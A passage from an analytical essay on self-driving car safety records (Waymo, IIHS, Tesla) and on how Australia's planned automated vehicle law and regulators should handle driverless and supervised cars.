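"There's been a moment of reckoning," Milford said. The technical problems had proved much harder than everyone hoped, and the economic case had become "messier and much less clear". In 2017 people had talked about a $7 trillion market, and now they were wondering whether driverless cars were viable at all. Milford saw the retreat up close because his partner Ford had just pulled out of Argo. But he also said driverless cars were "definitely not dead", and that no expert could be sure whether they would become widespread.

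He was right about most of the industry. Cruise, then offering driverless rides in San Francisco, later ended its programme after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Waymo, by contrast, drove about 50 million miles (80 million km) without a human driver from 2021 to 2024, and its total had reached 271.3 million miles (437 million km) by June 2026. More than four-fifths of that distance came in the final 18 months. Waymo's total in March was a little over 220 million miles, according to Quartz (2026), so the company was adding roughly 80 million km a quarter. At that pace, it would cover the 480 million km in the earlier calculation in about a year and a half.

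Milford's caution describes early 2023 well, but it is out of date on what the leading company can do. That progress doesn't settle his doubts about the economics, because a safe car can still lose money.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo compares its crashes with the number expected of average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published totals and percentages and include crashes that were the other party's fault.

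| Type of crash, to June 2026 | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The pedestrian figure comes closest to testing whether cars meet Milford's wish that they never hit anyone. Seven injury crashes in 437 million km is one per 62 million km, which is a far lower rate than that of human drivers but not zero. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, so its comparison does not show whether the cars cause fewer deaths.

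Waymo produced these figures itself, and they depend on its choices. For example, it raises the injury crash rate for human drivers on the assumption that 32 percent of those crashes go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74 percent instead of 82. Because police data omit vehicles that touched nothing, Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its car made no contact, even if the car may have contributed.

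The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports that companies had to file from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes among Waymo's driverless cars, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. That judgement is subjective, and if they had counted twice as many crashes, the reduction would have been 36 percent. They also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. No other company publishes its mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for Waymo's competitors.

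The results varied widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's own figure for injury crashes in San Francisco is 90 percent lower. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, but part of the gap is probably due to which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with. IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes.

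Both comparisons use all human drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones. This is the right standard for judging whether Waymo's cars make the roads safer than they are now. A sober, attentive driver would be a stricter standard, but nobody has reliable figures for how far such people drive. Raw crash counts don't help because they don't account for distance driven. Enrico (2026) reported in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

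Crash rates can also miss a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The cars in the construction zone hit nothing and nobody was hurt, so the incident would not have appeared in the injury figures. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then stopped freeway driving in all its markets, its second such halt in California that year.

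Milford had warned in 2021 that cars would handle road works badly unless someone told them about the change. The California incidents fit his warning, although the cause could have been the cars' perception or planning rather than their maps. Mulcrone (2026) reported in *‘Like Victorian drivers’* that Waymo is targeting Australia for expansion, so the problem may soon matter there. Waymo's record comes from American cities that it has mapped in advance. That record is good evidence of how its cars would perform on similar streets in Brisbane or Sydney, once Waymo has mapped them and adapted to local rules, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform on a Queensland country road with no centre line.

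## What Australian regulators should do

Milford summed up his view of regulation in December 2022, when he spoke to the news agency AAP for the story in which he described the industry's "moment of reckoning". Times News Group ran the story locally as *Dude, where's my self-driving car?* (2022).

- Irresponsible companies can harm the public, so the law has to protect people from being "screwed over".
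- Rules that are too "stifling" discourage companies from bringing useful technology to Australia.
- The law should therefore protect the public without driving those companies away.

Irresponsible companies are a real danger. In Tempe, Uber cut its test crews to one person and rarely checked whether that person was watching. The Australian government shares this worry. In a summary, its Office of Impact Analysis warns that automated vehicles may bring new safety risks that the market will not reduce by itself.

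A missing law can keep technology out, just as stifling rules can. Australian law assumes that every car has a human driver, so a company cannot run a commercial driverless service however safe its cars are. The carmakers' association, FCAI (2024), told a government consultation that early rules could attract developers. Waymo urged the government in 2024 to have its law ready by 2026, according to Startup Daily's *Google-backed Waymo's looking at testing its self-driving taxis in NSW* (2025). Strict rules don't always drive companies away. California requires reports from developers and has barred Waymo from its freeways, yet Waymo still runs taxis there. But Australia is a smaller market, so a company would spread the cost of meeting special Australian rules over fewer cars.

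Almost everyone, including Tesla and its critics, could accept Milford's conclusion, but they disagree about which rules are stifling. Milford did not tell AAP which rules he wanted, how much proof of safety a company should provide or who should pay after a crash. In 2021 he made a more specific proposal, that governments notify cars of roadworks and oversee shared maps, but it covers only maps. His 2024 comments in *‘May or may not ever happen’* were about when driverless cars might arrive.

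The level of proof regulators require matters most, because it can turn a reasonable law into a ban. To show that they are probably no worse than Waymo's human benchmark, driverless cars would have to drive 1.3 million km without an injury crash. A fleet of 50 cars, each covering 200 km a day, would take about 130 days to drive that far. But Waymo's cars have about one injury crash per 2.4 million km, including crashes that were someone else's fault, and a fleet that safe would still fail the test about 42 percent of the time. If the regulator wanted the same proof for deaths, the 50 cars would need more than 130 years. A better rule would start with a small fleet, count injuries and near misses, consider who caused them, and let the fleet grow as the evidence improves.

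### How the national scheme would work

The planned scheme covers Levels 3 to 5 and regulates both the car and the company behind it. An automated vehicle will have to meet a technical standard before a company can supply it in Australia. According to the Department of Infrastructure's *Automated vehicles*, Australia is writing a standard that adopts a United Nations regulation agreed in June 2026.

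The Automated Vehicle Safety Law would then apply for as long as the car is in use. A corporation would have to be certified as having the skills and resources to look after the automated driving system. It would also have a general safety duty, which would legally require it to keep the system safe throughout its use. A single national regulator would check that it did so, and a public register would show which corporation was responsible for each system. States and territories would change their laws on road rules, enforcement and insurance to match.

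The continuing duty matters because software changes after sale. If an update in a car's fifth year made it misread school zones, approval at the time of sale would not help, but the company would still have to fix the problem. Certifying the company is also sensible because many of Uber's failures were in risk assessment and staff supervision, which a test of the car alone could easily have missed.

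In the same AAP story, Ian Christensen, managing director of the transport research centre iMOVE, said a car will also have to pull over safely when it meets a situation it can't handle. He said the challenge for manufacturers was to make a car that could both recognise when it needed to pull over and do so. Milford makes a similar point about positioning systems in his slides.

A regulator could test this by covering a sensor, supplying an outdated map or driving in heavy rain, and counting how often the car detects the problem. It would also need to check where the car stops, since stopping in a tunnel or on a railway crossing may be worse than continuing. The test would still miss failures that nobody had thought to include. In Tempe the sensors were working, but the software never detected that its predictions about Herzberg were wrong.

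The scheme is clearer about who must keep a car safe than about who pays when it hurts someone. A regulator can pursue a company for breaching its duty, but an injured person also needs a way to get compensation. The National Transport Commission lists key decisions on injury insurance from 2019, but the law on drivers remains unsettled. Dudley-Nicholson's *Aussie road rules are not ready for self-driving cars* reported on a study in which researchers at three Australian universities examined what they call "the driver dilemma". They warned that existing laws could leave drivers and crash victims unsure of their legal position, and called for changes in states including Queensland and South Australia.

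### A law due in 2026

As of December 2026, Australia has no Automated Vehicle Safety Law. The Department of Infrastructure is still developing it.

Transport ministers decided on the main elements of a self-driving vehicle law after an impact statement from the National Transport Commission in June 2020, and agreed in 2022 that it would be a Commonwealth law. Collie reported in *Australian self-driving vehicle regulations due by 2026* that regulators had committed to having the regulations in place by then. The department and the commission consulted the public from April to June 2024 and received 63 submissions. In April 2025, the law firm HSF Kramer still expected the law in 2026 (*Insights on autonomous vehicles in Australia*, 2025). By October 2025, the government was aiming to finalise the rules by 2027, Startup Daily reported.

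On 21 November 2025 the ministers changed the plan to "conditional deployment" in select locations from 2027, with full national readiness "as soon as practical thereafter" (Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting, 2025). The 2027 date depends on each state and territory updating its legislation. The ministers' May 2026 communiqué covers rail freight, e-bikes and similar devices, and road safety, but has no item on automated vehicles (Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting, 2026).

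Tesla gives the latest date. In a submission to a parliamentary inquiry on 16 October 2026, it said the law is currently expected to take effect in 2029, according to Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026). Tesla is lobbying for a faster law and benefits from making the delay look long. But if it is right, the law will be three years late, and the first driverless cars could carry passengers for up to two years before it applies. Governments could cover the gap by making each early approval conditional on the company accepting the same safety duty. That would protect the public without making companies wait for every state to finish its legislation.

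Sally Stannard, who heads Queensland's transport department, said in AAP's *Self-driving car forecasts speed up after Tesla launch* that "we have to be ready" when regulation becomes the limiting factor.

### Tesla's supervised cars

The planned law would not cover the cars Australians can already buy. Tesla launched Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in Australia in September 2025, for $10,100 outright or $149 a month, Local Ipswich News reported. It can follow a route from start to finish, change lanes and respond to traffic lights, but it is Level 2, so the driver remains responsible for the car.

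The exclusion of Level 2 cars makes legal sense, because the new law would move responsibility from a human driver to a company, and a Level 2 car still has a human driver. It makes less sense as a safety policy, because drivers tend to stop watching a car that rarely errs. The planned law would impose no duty that its regulator could enforce over any of the incidents in the University of Queensland trial.

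Tesla told the inquiry that its cars had covered more than 160 million km in Australia and New Zealand with the system on, and that the system had helped reduce the risk from tired, speeding or distracted drivers. The distance alone doesn't show that the system reduced risk. Average American drivers would cover 160 million km without a death about 37 percent of the time, so even a record with no deaths would be weak evidence. Data on injury crashes would be much stronger evidence if Tesla published it along with the types of road and how often drivers intervened.

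A dispute in Melbourne shows how awkward the boundary is. Earlier in 2025, Tesla tested self-driving there without the approval of the Victorian government, which requires a permit for automated vehicle trials. The need for a permit should depend on what the company is testing, because a Level 4 prototype with a person behind the wheel can look just like a Level 2 car from the street, as Uber's test car did.

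Within weeks of the dispute becoming public, Tesla owners could use the supervised system on ordinary roads without a trial permit. If the permit rule did apply to the Melbourne test, Victoria was stricter with a company's test than with the many customers who would soon use similar technology. A trained tester is probably a safer supervisor than a customer, so the state should worry at least as much about customers.

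### Robotaxis in 2027

In its October submission, Tesla asks the government to support a trial of driverless vehicles in 2027 and to approve others until the national law is ready. The company has been showing its Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in Australian showrooms, but cannot test it on local roads.

The request is closer to existing policy than it sounds, since ministers have already agreed to conditional deployment from 2027 and states have permitted trials of various automated vehicles since 2012. It is harder to judge whether Tesla's cars are ready. A supervised Tesla that needed help on every day of a 100-day trial would be poorly suited to use as a taxi in which nobody can take the wheel. Tesla may have better software for its robotaxis, but regulators should require it to show this on Australian roads, with a safety driver in a car that has controls, before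 it tries a Cybercab.

Tesla also argues that bringing the law forward from 2029 to 2027 would save hundreds of lives and produce more than $10 billion in benefits, citing modelling by the Autonomous Vehicle Association of Australia. About 1,300 people die on Australian roads each year. To save even 200 lives within those two years, self-driving cars that cut deaths by 90 percent would have to do almost 9 percent of the country's driving from the start, which is implausible for a new service. The claim is easier to believe over decades, because an earlier law could bring forward the changeover to self-driving cars, but the benefit would then depend on how quickly people adopt them and how safe they prove to be.

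Waymo has a better safety record but has been less open about its plans. In October 2025 it wrote to the federal transport minister, Catherine King, to request a confidential briefing on its "2026 plans in Australia", according to Information Age's *Waymo wants to bring its robotaxis to Australia*. It was also arranging to meet Transport for NSW, the state transport agency, about trials in Sydney. Libatique reported in *Waymo in talks to test driverless taxis on Sydney roads* that the company had hired a lobbying firm but had not applied for a trial. A Waymo spokesperson told The Sizzle, a technology newsletter, that it had no specific plans or timeline to share. In late October 2026 Waymo was still pushing for Australian trials.

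Regulators could reasonably allow a small trial in inner Sydney based on Waymo's American record. They should want local evidence before letting the trial expand, especially about roadworks, which led to Waymo's latest trouble in California.

### Faster rules or more of them

Some critics think Australia has given safety too much weight in the balance Milford describes. A 2024 article in the Australian Financial Review, which the road research organisation ARRB has reproduced, complained of a "snail's pace" and blamed the fear that an automated vehicle might injure or kill someone. It objected to "bespoke Australian legislation" and to governments repeating trials as if lessons from elsewhere might not apply. The article goes further than Milford's warning about stifling rules by identifying the rules it says are doing the damage.

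The subject's difficulty only partly explains why Australia may take until 2029, since Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. Australia also has to coordinate its states and territories, which slows it down. In *Submission Automated Vehicle Safety Reforms*, Brady and Tranter (2024) saw clear similarities between the British scheme and the Australian proposal. Tranter, like Milford, works at QUT. The two lawyers supported both a national law and a national regulator.

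Some local testing is still necessary. In his research, Milford found unmarked rural roads and signs that foreign maps did not cover. It makes sense for regulators to borrow the technical standard, as Australia is now doing, and focus local testing on conditions that differ. For example, a car already shown to brake for pedestrians in Phoenix need not start from nothing in Brisbane, but it must be tested on reading Queensland school-zone signs.

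The Transport Workers Union wants much tighter limits to protect jobs. It has asked the government to reserve 95 percent of transport jobs for human drivers in the early rollout and at least 85 percent later. Milford wrote about driverless cars and jobs in 2016, but he didn't mention jobs in his comments to AAP. A quota would limit robotaxis even if they proved much safer than human drivers, so it could lead to avoidable deaths. Retraining and redeployment, which the union also wants, would help drivers without that risk.

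In *'Supervised' self-driving cars are here*, written after Tesla's launch, Milad Haghani and colleagues focused on the cars that the planned law leaves out. They noted that a new federal strategy barely addressed such systems, and proposed changes to licensing rules, safety testing, and accountability and transparency. Their call in The Conversation for "clear, modest guardrails" is similar in spirit to Milford's position, but goes further by including Level 2 systems and suggesting ways to regulate them. They cite California, which publishes annual reports from all companies testing automated systems on their disengagements, when the system or its driver ends automated control, and the European Union, which requires manufacturers to keep and share data from critical safety systems for crash investigations.

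The legal scholar Sandeep Gopalan has also called for compulsory data sharing. Milford's mapping proposal depended on sharing too, but mainly to help cars navigate, whereas safety data would help outsiders judge the companies. Walsh's proposed crash investigator would need the same safety data.

Of these proposals, compulsory data reporting is the best place to start, and Australia could introduce it before the national law is finished. Companies already record much of what a regulator would need, so it should cost little compared with a special Australian vehicle. Counting only disengagements would reward companies whose drivers wait too long to intervene. Regulators should therefore require data on crashes, interventions and distance driven, separated by road type and software version, for supervised Teslas as well as robotaxis. Licensing changes could teach owners what a Level 2 car can't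 do, but they would be weaker protection because a driver who passes a test can still get bored an hour into a trip.
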